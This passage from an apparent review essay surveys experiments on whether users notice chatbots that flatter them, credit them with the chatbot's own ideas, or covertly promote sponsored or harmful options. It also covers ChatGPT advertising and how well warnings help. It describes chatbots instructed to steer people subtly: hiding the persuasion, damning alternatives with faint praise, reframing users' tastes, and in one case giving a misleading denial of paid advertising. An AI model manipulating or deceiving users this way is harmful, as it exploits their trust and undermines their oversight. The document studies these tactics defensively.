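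People can also misjudge how much a conversation has changed their opinions. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had people in the UK talk aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes on whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. The 616 participants rated their opinion from 0 to 10 before and after. One group recorded their own views instead of talking to the chatbot. The researchers told the chatbot which position to hold, if any, but never told it to persuade anyone.

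| Position given to the chatbot | Shift compared with people who recorded their own views | Conversations in which it brought in new evidence | Conversations in which it addressed the user's own reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not far enough | 0.96 towards "not far enough" | 98% | 85% |
| None | 0.37 towards "not far enough" | 73% | 74% |
| Too far | 0.38 towards "too far" | 88% | 52% |

The chatbot moved opinions about two and a half times as far when it argued that feminism hadn't gone far enough as when it argued the opposite. Yet participants' ratings of its persuasiveness didn't differ significantly between the three groups. A user who relied on how persuasive the conversation felt would therefore have had little idea how much it had changed her mind. Opinions also moved in one direction on average in the group where the chatbot had no instruction to take a side, which fits poorly with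 the belief that chatbots are mirrors.

Participants found the chatbot more persuasive, and felt that it agreed with them more, when it was sycophantic, for example when it praised their insight and softened any disagreement. Sycophancy had no detectable link with how far their opinions moved, but this is weak evidence that there was no effect. Another AI model judged about nine in ten conversations to be sycophantic, which left only around 40 others for comparison. Opposite effects in two of the groups could also have cancelled out if the researchers measured opinion change in one fixed direction, as they did in their main analysis.

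The study covered one subject and one model, which OpenAI has since retired. Participants also weren't asked whether the chatbot was biased or whose ideas they ended up with. But the study shows that a chatbot can validate a person and steer her in the same conversation. If she mainly notices the validation, she may remember the conversation as one in which she explained her own views.

### Chatbots that give the user the credit

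Unlike a writing assistant, which leaves the user to claim an idea herself, a chatbot can encourage this kind of memory by telling her that its ideas were hers. *Dead Cognitions* (Tuor, 2026) calls this "attribution laundering". For example, a user types a half-formed thought, and the chatbot replies with something like "building on your insight" before giving a conclusion that she hadn't reached.

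Tuor argues that training chatbots on people's preferences will teach them to give users undeserved credit. He imagines two replies to a muddled question. One says that the user may be confusing two issues and offers to separate them. The other says that she has touched on an important tension and offers to draw out what she was getting at. He thinks people will nearly always prefer the second, so training will encourage it. He argues that users who accept the credit will overestimate their own part in the work, which will make them less likely to notice undeserved credit the next time. The chatbot will also feel more valuable to them, so they will use it more.

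If he is right, these replies could strengthen the mirror belief, because a user who keeps hearing that the ideas were hers has some reason to think the chatbot adds nothing. She would credit her prompt for the chatbot's ideas, much as some students in the debugging experiment blamed their prompts for its failures.

*Dead Cognitions* is an essay and reports no experiment. It cites research showing that chatbots flatter people, but that research doesn't establish that chatbots credit users with the chatbots' own ideas, or that people prefer or believe such replies.

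Tuor offers the essay itself as an example. He wrote it with Claude, which he lists as co-author, and marked his own ideas in green and Claude's in blue. The coloured text is 28% green and 72% blue by character count. In one of the prompts listed in an appendix, he complains that Claude got the colours wrong. It had credited him with finding a gap in earlier research, although Claude had done the literature review, and had failed to credit him with the idea of using colours. Only the first mistake fits his theory, and ordinary confusion could explain both.

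Later he noticed that the draft called his contributions "high-leverage conceptual moves", and he suspected that this was also undeserved credit. He left the phrase in for attentive readers to find. These examples come from one person who was looking for the problem and caught it, so they are weak evidence about how often it happens or whether most users would miss it. His first prompt had also asked for a piece arguing that training makes chatbots "Master Manipulators", so an agreeable chatbot would have supplied arguments for that conclusion whether or not it was true.

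Researchers could test the main steps fairly easily. They could show people two versions of a reply that differ only in phrases such as "building on your insight", ask which they prefer, and later ask how much of the result was their own work.

### Don't books and friends do the same?

People often pick up ideas from books and friends and forget where they got them. A good teacher may even lead pupils to an answer so that they feel they found it themselves. If this is harmless, it isn't obvious why taking ideas from chatbots should be different.

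Misattribution does no harm in itself, as the objection says. The woman who hadn't thought of her relationship as beneficial seems to have gained from the idea, and would have gained just as much if she had later forgotten its source. Misattribution becomes a problem when a user would have judged the idea differently had she remembered where it came from. For example, she might want to know that a reason for buying a particular phone came from the phone's maker.

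Forgetting can also make one source look like two. Suppose the user writing to the school thinks there is a 50% chance that phones make bullying worse. Her assistant is as reliable as the adviser in the cat example, who agrees with 80% of correct claims and 30% of incorrect ones. If she gives its suggestion the same weight as the adviser's opinion, she should become about 73% sure. A month later, believing that the idea was hers, she asks the same assistant about it and it agrees. If she counts this as a second opinion, she will become about 88% sure, even though she has only heard the first opinion again. The same could happen with a friend, but the friend might remember suggesting the idea and tell her so.

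These experiments don't show that chatbots influence people more than books or friends do. Writing with the assistant changed people's minds more than reading a short list of arguments did. The list was the closest thing to a book in the experiments, but it is a poor substitute for a persuasive one, and nobody compared the assistant with a friend.

One hidden instruction to a chatbot can put the same idea into thousands of people's drafts, and each of them then rewrites it in her own words. Bhat and colleagues found that people who wrote with an assistant covered a narrower range of topics than those who wrote alone. If such writers later compare their views, they may mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. Naaman told Science News that changing the votes of 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could be enough to swing an election. His experiments don't show that an assistant could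 do this, because the researchers made the assistants strongly one-sided and measured only short-term changes in opinion.

A bestselling book can also spread one idea to many people, but its readers all see the same text, and critics can quote it and argue with it. A writing assistant gives each person different sentences, so perhaps only the company can see the pattern. Users could help by reporting slanted suggestions, but someone who thinks the point about bullying was her own won't know to report it.

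## Whether users notice hidden developer objectives

Someone who thinks chatbots are mirrors is at least partly right about sycophancy, because the chatbot is responding to what she said. A hidden developer objective is harder for her to spot because the slant comes from someone outside the conversation, such as the company that built the chatbot or an advertiser who pays that company. Her belief attributes every answer to the user's input, so it leaves out this third party.

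Leaving out a possible cause is worse than thinking it unlikely, because under Bayes' rule no amount of evidence can raise a probability of zero. In the earlier phone example, a user who saw a 10% chance that the operator was favouring brand A could raise that only to about 15% after one recommendation. Suppose she then learns that ten friends separately asked the same question and all got brand A. The chance of ten such answers is about 11% with favouritism (0.8¹⁰) and 0.1% without it (0.5¹⁰), so they alone would take her from 10% to 92%. Someone who started at 1% would reach 53%. The strict mirror belief puts the chance of favouritism at zero, so the same answers would leave it there. People do sometimes give up beliefs they were certain of, but the believer would first have to stop attributing her friends' results to their wording or luck.

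### A shop assistant with a favourite book

In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) asked 528 people in the UK which of two Haruki Murakami novels they would buy, *Norwegian Wood* or *Kafka on the Shore*. The books had similar prices and ratings. Participants first had ten minutes to chat with ReadMentorAI, a shopping assistant that ran on GPT-4. The researchers had instructed it in the system prompt to favour one book subtly and without lying. The favoured book depended on the participant's group.

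The researchers estimate that about 36% of participants would have chosen differently if the assistant had favoured the other book. They compared two groups, since nobody did the task twice. For example, if 68% chose *Norwegian Wood* when the assistant favoured it and 32% chose it when the assistant favoured the other book, the difference would be 36 points. The study had no neutral assistant for comparison. If neutral advice would have produced a result halfway between the two, steering in either direction changed about 18% of choices.

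The assistant often used participants' own words to promote the book it was assigned. One participant liked fantasy and crime novels. The assistant admitted that these tastes pointed to *Kafka on the Shore*, where cats talk and fish fall from the sky. But it was supposed to promote *Norwegian Wood*, so it asked whether the participant enjoyed reading outside their usual genres. When the participant said yes, it praised their "adventurous spirit" and gave that as a reason to read *Norwegian Wood*. In another conversation, where it was promoting *Kafka on the Shore*, it told a fan of thrillers that the book had suspense.

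The assistant could therefore use a reader's tastes to argue for either book, as a match or as a refreshing change. The system prompt told it to make customers believe that the favoured book "more closely aligns with their preferences". A user who believes chatbots are mirrors would find her own preferences in every recommendation and might think they fully explained it, even though the seller had already chosen which book to favour.

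Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether the assistant had tried to influence their choices, and 39% said no. Of those who said yes, 96% named the right book. Anyone guessing would be right half the time, so only about 7% of those who said yes can have been guessing. This means about 57% of all participants detected the steering.

Participants were probably more likely to detect the steering than people would be in ordinary use. The instructions had told everyone that the assistant represented a seller who preferred to sell some books over others, so participants didn't have to think of the third party themselves. They could also win a £2 bonus for correctly answering the questions about steering.

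### Five ways to promote a book

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) ran a larger and more realistic test in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. In it, 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books chose one to receive from a catalogue of 5,495. The software randomly designated one in five of the books each person saw as "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others used a chatbot running on one of five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The choice of model made no significant difference to the results.

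The researchers promoted the sponsored books in five ways:

- **Search placement:** the search page listed them first, without saying why.
- **Chat placement:** the chatbot showed them first but described every book neutrally.
- **Persuasion:** the chatbot had an instruction to talk people into choosing them.
- **Persuasion with a label:** the chatbot had the same instruction, but participants got a warning beforehand and saw the word "Sponsored" beside these books.
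- **Concealed persuasion:** the chatbot also had an instruction to hide what it was doing.

Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias or promotional steering. Those who had noticed it also named the books they thought the system had favoured.

| Promotion | Chose a sponsored book | Reported bias | Share of the books they named that were sponsored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% |
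| Chat placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% |
| Persuasion with a label | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference by itself, but sponsored choices more than doubled when the chatbot was told to persuade people. At least 39% of the persuasion group chose a sponsored book without reporting bias, assuming that everyone who did report bias also chose one.

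The researchers combined the last two columns into a single detection score, which counts people who reported no bias as zero. The score was 17.9% for persuasion, 35.1% with the label and 9.5% with concealment. It is low mainly because few people noticed any bias. Those who noticed persuasion usually named the right books.

The label and warning nearly doubled the share of people who reported bias. Sponsored choices fell from 61.2% to 55.5%, but this could be chance, since the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 15-point drop to a 4-point rise. Oddly, 60% of people who had received a warning and seen the labels still reported no bias. Salvi and colleagues suggest that these people noticed the labels but didn't connect them to how the chatbot was arguing. Some may also have thought that steering doesn't count as bias once the seller has admitted to it.

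Concealment made the persuasion less noticeable but also less effective. The share of people who reported bias fell to 14.6%, statistically indistinguishable from the share on the search page, where the few who complained mostly named the wrong books. Sponsored choices fell by about 20 percentage points but stayed well above the level for placement alone. The more obvious version would therefore bring a sponsor more sales, though a sponsor worried about complaints might accept the loss.

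The chatbots' methods help explain why so few people noticed. In the persuasion group, the models tied a book to the user's stated tastes 65 percentage points more often when it was sponsored. They also gave sponsored books much longer descriptions and used caveats or lukewarm language far more often for the others. This faint praise for the alternatives predicted sponsored choices better than enthusiasm for the sponsored books did, though this is only a correlation, because each model chose its own methods in each conversation. But a user who reads a dull description will probably conclude that the book is dull, since she can't see how the chatbot would have described it if no book had been sponsored.

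### Noticing the steering and following it anyway

Noticing the steering seems to do surprisingly little to protect people's choices. In the experiment with the two novels, the assistant significantly influenced even participants who noticed what it was doing. Its effect was somewhat larger on those who didn't notice, but a difference of that size would arise by chance about 9% of the time. Fisher and colleagues found much the same with politically biased chatbots.

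People who notice steering may differ in other ways from people who don't. The group that saw the warning label is a better test because the researchers decided who got the warning, though it is imperfect because they recruited that group in February 2026 and the group without the warning in January. The result was similar, with more than half of the warned group still choosing a sponsored book.

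This isn't necessarily irrational, because a customer can know that the assistant is meant to sell her *Norwegian Wood* and still find the book appealing, especially if what the assistant tells her is true. Salvi and colleagues also let participants swap their book for a dollar, and people who had used a persuasive chatbot were about as likely to keep their book as people who had used the search page. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone decide again, the share who kept their book fell by only about five percentage points in the persuasion groups.

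The steering may have done these readers little harm, but the software picked the sponsored books at random from those that matched a request, so they were no worse than the rest on average. A real sponsor might pay because its product would lose a fair comparison. Around two-thirds of participants also preferred the dollar, which suggests most of them didn't care much which book they got.

If noticing a hidden objective rarely changes what people choose, the mirror belief may harm their choices less than its effect on detection would suggest. Detection still matters for user oversight, because a customer who realises that the assistant favours one book can report it or warn her friends, even if she buys the book.

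### Seeing the brand but not the advertisement

People can also notice what a hidden objective has added to an answer without recognising it as advertising. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that worked products into its answers. The 179 participants, in the United States, thought they were assessing the chatbot's personality and used it for everyday tasks such as planning meals or drafting a cover letter. A control group had no advertisements. For everyone else, the system picked a product related to the topic, and the chatbot mentioned it wherever it was remotely relevant, on average about eight times per conversation.

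Depending on the group, between 67% and 88% of the people who got advertisements noticed products or brands in the answers, but fewer realised these were advertising. One said, "I felt like it was just giving suggestions." Another noticed two companies that sell online courses and assumed the chatbot "must have mentioned those simply because they are popular". Some people mistook the links to advertisers' websites for references, which made the chatbot seem better informed.

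Some groups also saw a "Sponsored" link in the corner of each answer that contained an advertisement. About half the people in these groups didn't notice it, and only three or four clicked on it. But the label made people trust the chatbot less. People rated GPT-4o, the stronger of the two models, as more credible and helpful with unlabeled advertisements than with no advertisements. A company that went by these ratings would have a reason to leave the label off.

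Other participants grew suspicious, and about 18 asked the chatbot about the advertising. One pointed out that it had mentioned the same company three times and asked whether it was a "spokesbot". Asking didn't always help. When one participant asked whether it was being paid to advertise, the chatbot said no, and the participant later complained that it had tried to mislead them with something "technically true".

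### Aims that harm the user

In the experiments with books, participants risked only ending up with a novel they might enjoy slightly less. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave chatbots aims that went against the user's interests. Their 233 participants considered imaginary decisions about purchases, such as a fitness tracker or weight-loss medication, or about emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. A harmful purchase might be a product that didn't exist or one with a subscription that would eventually exceed the buyer's budget.

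Participants rated the options, discussed them with a GPT-4o chatbot for at least ten turns, and rated them again. One version of the chatbot tried to help, another had a secret instruction to promote a particular harmful option, and a third had the same instruction plus a list of manipulation techniques from psychology.

| Decision and chatbot | Switched to a harmful option | Found the chatbot helpful | Mentioned a possible ulterior motive |
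|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases, helpful chatbot | 28.3% | 97.5% | 0% |
| Purchases, secret aim | 61.4% | 86.8% | 13.2% |
| Purchases, secret aim and techniques | 59.6% | 78.9% | 28.9% |
| Emotional problems, helpful chatbot | 12.8% | 87.1% | 2.5% |
| Emotional problems, secret aim | 42.3% | 86.4% | 8.1% |
| Emotional problems, secret aim and techniques | 41.5% | 75.6% | 9.7% |

(The paper's abstract gives 35.8% for purchases with the helpful chatbot and 62.3% with the secret aim, which would make the gap slightly smaller.)

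The list of techniques didn't make the chatbot better at changing people's decisions. The list may have made people more suspicious about purchases, but each group had only about 39 people, so the difference between 13% and 29% could be due to chance.

The last column is the closest any of these studies came to measuring unprompted suspicion. The researchers didn't ask about ulterior motives, so these participants raised the subject themselves in comments on the chatbot. Others may have had doubts and not mentioned them. For emotional problems, the differences between the three chatbots were small enough that they could be due to chance. Shopping advice may remind people that somebody profits from a sale, whereas it's harder to guess who would gain from bad advice about a friend. If so, a hidden aim is hardest to notice when there is no obvious seller, and that is also when a chatbot talking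 about the user's feelings might seem most like a mirror.

### Whom users blame

The second premise of the argument about steering was that a believer who attributes a slant to her own wording doesn't look for another cause. Similarly, the people who noticed the brand names and thought they appeared because the brands were popular had an innocent explanation and apparently saw no reason to look further.

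But they attributed the names to the brands' popularity or the model's training, not to their own wording. The premise may therefore be true of any innocent explanation, including the database theory, and believers may not differ much from other people. The person who asked about a "spokesbot" also shows that people can start looking again when they keep seeing evidence.

Shi and colleagues asked participants who was responsible for the replies they found manipulative. Some blamed companies and developers, some blamed the model, and some blamed users. Many thought responsibility was shared or unclear.

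Only the first of these answers leads towards a hidden developer objective. A person who blames the model already has an explanation, and may be no more likely than someone who sees the chatbot as a mirror to ask who gave it instructions. One participant, shown academic references that the chatbot had probably invented, described it as "making things up to look authoritative", which treats the model as the one with something to gain.

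People can also blame users without holding the mirror belief. Someone might know that the company caused the slant and still think users are responsible for checking what they read. A believer, meanwhile, could think that her wording caused a bad answer but still blame the company for not building a more robust chatbot.

Many participants spread the blame, which seems to count against the second premise because it suggests that people can accept one cause and still consider others. However, the interviewer had just asked them who was responsible, a question that a believer supposedly never asks herself. The participants could also compare two replies. In the lamp example, 31 of the 34 recognised the product placement, but they had the neutral answer right beside it. In the bookshop experiment, where people saw only one version, 22% reported any bias.

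Nobody has tested the second premise directly. A researcher could show people a slanted answer, ask half of them to explain the slant, and then compare how often each half suspected the company. If the premise is right, people who have just attributed the slant to the wording of their own question should be the least suspicious.

### Advertising in ChatGPT in late 2026

Advertising in chatbots is now a large business. Microsoft had put advertisements in Bing Chat by 2023, and Tang and colleagues report that its successor, Copilot, and Poe used people's chat histories to personalise advertisements. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports that ChatGPT's advertising platform launched in February 2026. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) says the platform was earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year by 31 August, and presents advertising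 as a way to keep a free version available.

On 21 October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported more than 100,000 advertisers so far and a total of 89 countries. (The Information gives 83 countries, but its figure of 63 for September plus the 26 new ones makes 89.) More than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week.

*OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a system in which a language model infers what the user wants over several messages, and an auction then decides which sponsored placement to show. Two people who type different things may see different advertisements, so the result could look like a reflection of each of them, but advertisers also influence the choice through the auction.

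OpenAI tells the public that it sells advertising space in ChatGPT and has published principles for its ads. The ads can also look quite different from an answer. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) shows a new format with product pictures and "Learn more" buttons, which appears while the user waits for ChatGPT to make an image. Schoon's *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (2026) describes the format as a test.

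The experiments tested a chatbot whose own recommendations served a sponsor. A placement that the user can recognise as an advertisement is different, because it isn't a hidden developer objective. The experiments aren't evidence that ChatGPT's recommendations serve sponsors, but they show that most customers probably wouldn't notice if a company made its chatbot do this.

A company can also announce an arrangement publicly without disclosing it in individual answers. Werner and colleagues cite OpenAI's partnership with the publisher Axel Springer, which they say is designed to direct people who ask ChatGPT for news to the publisher's outlets. A reader who missed the announcement would see only a link to a newspaper.

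Visible advertisements could weaken the mirror belief by reminding people that a company with its own customers runs the chatbot. They could also make people less careful by leading them to assume that anything not labeled as an ad is free of commercial influence.

### What the researchers asked beforehand

None of these five studies measured participants' mental models of chatbots before showing them slanted answers. Salvi and colleagues came fairly close with four questions about attitudes to AI, including one about AI's influence on people's decisions. Sabour and colleagues used a questionnaire on attitudes to AI and several on personality. They found weak evidence that people who trusted AI more made worse purchasing decisions, but this could be chance. Shi and colleagues asked participants to rate their own understanding of how language models work, and these ratings had no clear link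 with how much manipulation the participants recognised.

Attitudes and self-rated knowledge are poor measures of how people think chatbots work. Someone who sees a chatbot as a mirror and someone who sees it as a database could both trust AI, feel comfortable using it and rate their understanding at three out of five. So these studies can show how often people in general miss a hidden aim, but not whether people who see chatbots as mirrors miss it more often.

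The bookshop experiment does allow a rough guess at how large the difference might be. Suppose that everyone who got the warning looked for steering, so that looking gives a 40% chance of noticing it. Suppose also, as in the earlier example, that 30% of non-believers and 10% of believers look without a warning. For 22.3% of non-believers to notice persuasion overall, about 15% of those who weren't looking must notice it anyway. The gap between non-believers and believers would then be

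(0.30 − 0.10) × (0.40 − 0.15) = 0.05

or about 5 percentage points. The shares who look are invented, and the labels probably made looking more effective than it would normally be, so the real gap could be quite different.

Researchers would need about 1,000 believers and 1,000 other people for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 5 points. If only 4% of people hold the belief, researchers would have to screen about 25,000 to find enough believers. They would also have to screen them weeks in advance, because a question about whether a company could give its chatbot hidden instructions would make participants think of the company just before the test.

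## Whether changing users' beliefs protects them

Researchers can study how a belief about chatbots affects people by giving randomly chosen people a description of the chatbot, or a warning about it, and seeing what changes. They don't have to find people who already hold the mirror belief.

A description or warning could change what users think of the chatbot, whether they notice a slant in its answers, and how much the slant influences them. One of these can change without the others. A customer who reads that a shop's chatbot works on commission may trust it less, but still not notice which phone it is promoting and buy that one. Another customer may not notice the slant either, but may be a little more careful than usual, compare prices, and buy something else. A study that finds only a drop in trust therefore hasn't shown that the warning protected anyone.

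### Telling people what a chatbot is

In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023) told some participants that a chatbot had caring motives, some that it was manipulative and some that it had no motives. All of them then talked to the same chatbot. People who believed it cared found it more trustworthy, more empathetic and better at its job. The "no motives" description is close to what the mirror belief implies about motive. But the study measured people's impressions of the chatbot, so it doesn't show whether people who think a chatbot has no motives are easier to steer.

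*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* also measured reliance. In its first experiment, 470 Americans watched a video of under five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, or watched no video. The companion video made people attribute more thoughts and feelings to the models. The machine video made people more positive about language models, not warier. Its viewers' overall feelings about the models averaged 4.98 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.48 among people who saw no video, and they were more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted.

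Nine months later, another 604 people watched the same videos or none, and answered eight difficult factual questions with the help of a chatbot's prepared answers. Half of these answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. According to one answer, people could dive at a sunken city, but diving there was banned. Participants agreed with the chatbot about 75% of the time whichever video they had seen.

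The machine video made people more selective. Those who had watched it agreed with 87% of the consistent answers but only 57% of the self-contradictory ones, a wider gap than in the other groups. The benefit is modest because half of the self-contradictory answers were right, so rejecting more of them wouldn't by itself make anyone more accurate. Being more selective in this way probably wouldn't help much against a hidden developer objective either, since a chatbot can recommend a sponsor's phone without contradicting itself.

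### Three labels on a flattering chatbot

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested warnings about sycophancy directly. They asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o and had an instruction to treat the person's actions as justified. For a quarter of the participants, nothing appeared above the chat. The others saw one of three banners throughout the conversation:

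- **Basic:** "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- **Sycophancy:** the chatbot is AI and "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong".
- **Impact:** the sycophancy warning, plus a sentence about harm to people's relationships and well-being.

The table gives effects as Cohen's *d*, which is the difference from the group without a banner divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much people's ratings vary). "None" means the effect was not statistically significant.

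| What participants rated | Basic | Sycophancy | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | none | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Performance trust in the chatbot | none | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Its objectivity | none | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | none | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Quality of its replies | none | none | −0.14 |
| Feeling understood and cared for | none | none | none |
| Being in the right | none (−0.05) | none (−0.08) | none (−0.09) |
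| Willingness to repair the conflict | none (+0.03) | none (+0.06) | none (−0.01) |

Even the largest of these effects is small (*d* = −0.18). If two people were picked at random, one who saw the sycophancy banner and one who saw no banner, the one who saw it would have less moral trust in the chatbot about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the banner had no effect.

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that the explicit labels changed what people thought of the chatbot but not how far it swayed them. The difference is less clear than this suggests. The sycophancy label lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 and participants' belief that they were in the right by 0.08. Only the first drop is statistically significant, but the two are almost the same size.

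The researchers had also decided in advance to count a label as ineffective only if they could rule out an improvement of 0.15 or more. For people's belief that they were right, the plausible improvement went up to 0.19 with the sycophancy label and 0.20 with the impact label, so by this rule the researchers could not rule out that the labels slightly reduced that belief. The evidence that the labels were ineffective is firmer for repairing the conflict, at least with the impact label, where the plausible improvement was no higher than 0.09.

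But even on the most hopeful reading, most of the influence remains. If the standard deviation was about 1.5 points on the seven-point scale, an improvement of 0.20 standard deviations would be 0.3 points. By comparison, in the earlier live chats about conflicts, people whose chatbot took their side felt about one point more in the right than people whose chatbot opposed them.

The sycophancy label expresses roughly what people who hold the mirror belief already think, that a chatbot would agree with them even if they were wrong. If they respond to their belief as these participants responded to the label, they will trust a flattering chatbot slightly less and still come away feeling justified. A belief held for months might work better than a banner someone has just read, though nobody has tested this.

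Another approach is inoculation, which shows people how a form of manipulation works before they meet it. *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models* (Marvel and Ju, 2026), cited by Ibrahim and colleagues, found that warning labels did not stop sycophantic AI from making people overconfident in political discussions. Research on other media suggests that recognising manipulation and judging what is true are separate skills. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) describes five studies with 7,286 people in which inoculation made people better at identifying emotional manipulation, but improved their ability to tell true from false only when they also got a reminder to think about accuracy.

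### A warning that reduced persuasion

Warnings sometimes reduce a chatbot's influence. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans discuss politics with a chatbot that was trying to change their minds. In the first of two experiments, GPT-4.1 discussed housing policy. In the second, Grok 4.5 discussed one of 15 subjects, such as family values. The chatbot argued against the participant's position, or for a randomly chosen side if she had started near the middle of the opinion scale.

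Before the conversation, some participants read a short warning that language models make honest mistakes but "can also have motives beyond just providing accurate information". They also read that people can prompt the models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models' answers may emphasise one side. Across both experiments, the warnings reduced the change in participants' attitudes by 48% (plausible range 37% to 60%).

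That percentage is less precise than it looks. On a 100-point scale, the average reduction was 2.06 points, while attitudes in the groups without a warning moved an average of 8.42 points towards the chatbot's side. Dividing the first number by the second gives a reduction of about a quarter, which differs from the original percentage because the averages give different weights to the topics and experiments. Some of the 8.42 points also may not be persuasion, because people who give an extreme rating once tend to give a milder one the next time, and the chatbot usually argued in the milder direction. If so, the warning removed a larger share of the real persuasion than either figure.

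In the second experiment, some participants also learned which side the chatbot would argue for. This made no detectable difference beyond the general warning. Nor did the warnings significantly lower people's trust in generative AI as a whole. So the labels in the conflict experiment lowered trust without clearly reducing influence, while these warnings reduced influence without clearly lowering trust. (The trust questions weren't the same, since Ibrahim and colleagues asked about the particular chatbot.)

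The warning contradicts almost every part of the mirror belief, because it tells users that a chatbot can have an aim and that somebody else can give it one. Its effect is therefore the best evidence so far that correcting the belief would help people resist steering. But Orchinik and Rand didn't ask participants beforehand what they believed about chatbots, so the warning may have worked by reminding people of something they already knew.

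This warning worked when others didn't. In the autocomplete experiments, people who had read that their writing assistant was biased shifted their views just as much as those who hadn't, and the "Sponsored" label on books did not clearly reduce sales. A warning about motives may help most when the chatbot openly argues against the user's view. A person who supports denser housing and hears a chatbot argue against it can tell which statements to be suspicious of. A flattering chatbot agrees with her, and an autocomplete suggestion looks like the rest of her own sentence, so it is harder for her to tell what to question. But the experiments also differed in their subjects, models and wording of the warnings, so this explanation is a guess. Researchers could test it by giving the same warning to people whose chatbot argues for their existing view and people whose chatbot argues against it.

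### Alerts during the conversation

A warning might also work better if it came at the moment of manipulation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues built a browser tool that uses a separate AI model to check each of a chatbot's replies. When the model finds something manipulative, such as flattery or favouritism towards a brand, an animated dog alerts the user. They tested the tool with 150 people, who used a chatbot to plan a trip and research a work presentation while it steered them at set points.

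Some participants learned about the manipulative techniques beforehand, and others got alerts as they chatted. In each group, some only had to read the message, while others also had to write a response. A fifth group, which had no help, followed 71.7% of the chatbot's slanted recommendations. People who only had to read the alerts followed 53.7%, a significant improvement. Those who also had to respond to the alerts followed 63.0%, which was not clearly different from either figure. Neither version of the advance briefing produced a significant improvement.

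Participants could also flag replies they found manipulative, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one. The alerts didn't significantly increase flagging or how aware people said they had been of the manipulation. Sycophancy was the hardest kind to spot. Participants flagged it 4% of the time and followed 77% of the recommendations that came with it.

People may have recognised the problem once the dog barked at a reply, but seen no point in flagging it themselves. This is a simpler explanation than that the alerts protected them without helping them detect problems. With about 30 people in each group, the size of the improvement is also uncertain. The alerts may have helped by identifying which replies to doubt, without changing anyone's general beliefs about chatbots.

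### Why a warning might not be enough

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may work through feelings that a warning doesn't change. Their labels didn't reduce how understood, validated and cared for participants felt. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, most people who chose a sycophantic chatbot did so because it was easy to talk to and made them feel understood, rather than for the quality of its advice. Chan and Sengupta (2010), whom Ibrahim and colleagues cite, found that flattery from humans can influence people who recognise it as insincere.

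However, in the earlier conflict experiments, a warm style made no significant difference to how much people felt they were in the right. If feeling cared for were the main cause, a warm style should have increased that feeling.

Another suggestion is that people accept the warning but think it applies to others, which psychologists call the third-person effect. The label's wording may have encouraged this, because someone who is sure she treated her sister fairly can agree that chatbots flatter people who are wrong and conclude that she isn't one of them. Dan Jurafsky, one of the researchers, says in Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) that users know chatbots flatter them but don't know how the flattery affects them. The impact label included some of this information but worked no better than the shorter label. However, it described effects on people in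 general, so it may not have felt any more personal.

The researchers also wonder whether a warning gives people false confidence that they understand the system. They cite Puppart and Aru (2025), who gave high-school students a short text about how ChatGPT works and its limitations, then had them solve maths puzzles with ChatGPT's help. The text did not significantly reduce how often students accepted wrong suggestions, and it made them ignore correct ones more often. This is poor calibration, but not overconfidence in ChatGPT. If the labels had given people false confidence, those who saw them should also have been easier to sway than those who didn't. People who saw the labels were, if anything, slightly less sure that they were right.

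A simpler explanation is that a label can't add what the chatbot leaves out. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were significantly less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or their point of view. A user who argued with her sister may discount the chatbot's verdict, but she still hasn't heard her sister's side. Ibrahim and colleagues propose chatbots that offer several perspectives, or ask questions before taking a side, and these changes would address the omission directly.

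A warning may not be enough to protect even a perfectly rational user. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated users who update their beliefs correctly and found that a sycophantic chatbot could still make them dangerously confident in false beliefs. Warning the simulated users did not solve the problem, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site.

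The earlier example about keeping a cat illustrates one reason. Agreement should take the user from 60% to 80% if it comes from the good adviser, but leave her at 60% if it comes from the chatbot that says yes to 95% of claims. Suppose a label convinces her that there is an even chance she is talking to that chatbot rather than the adviser. She should then expect agreement 87.5% of the time if she is right and 62.5% if she is wrong, so after one yes her confidence should be

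(0.6 × 0.875) / (0.6 × 0.875 + 0.4 × 0.625) = 0.525 / 0.775 ≈ 0.68

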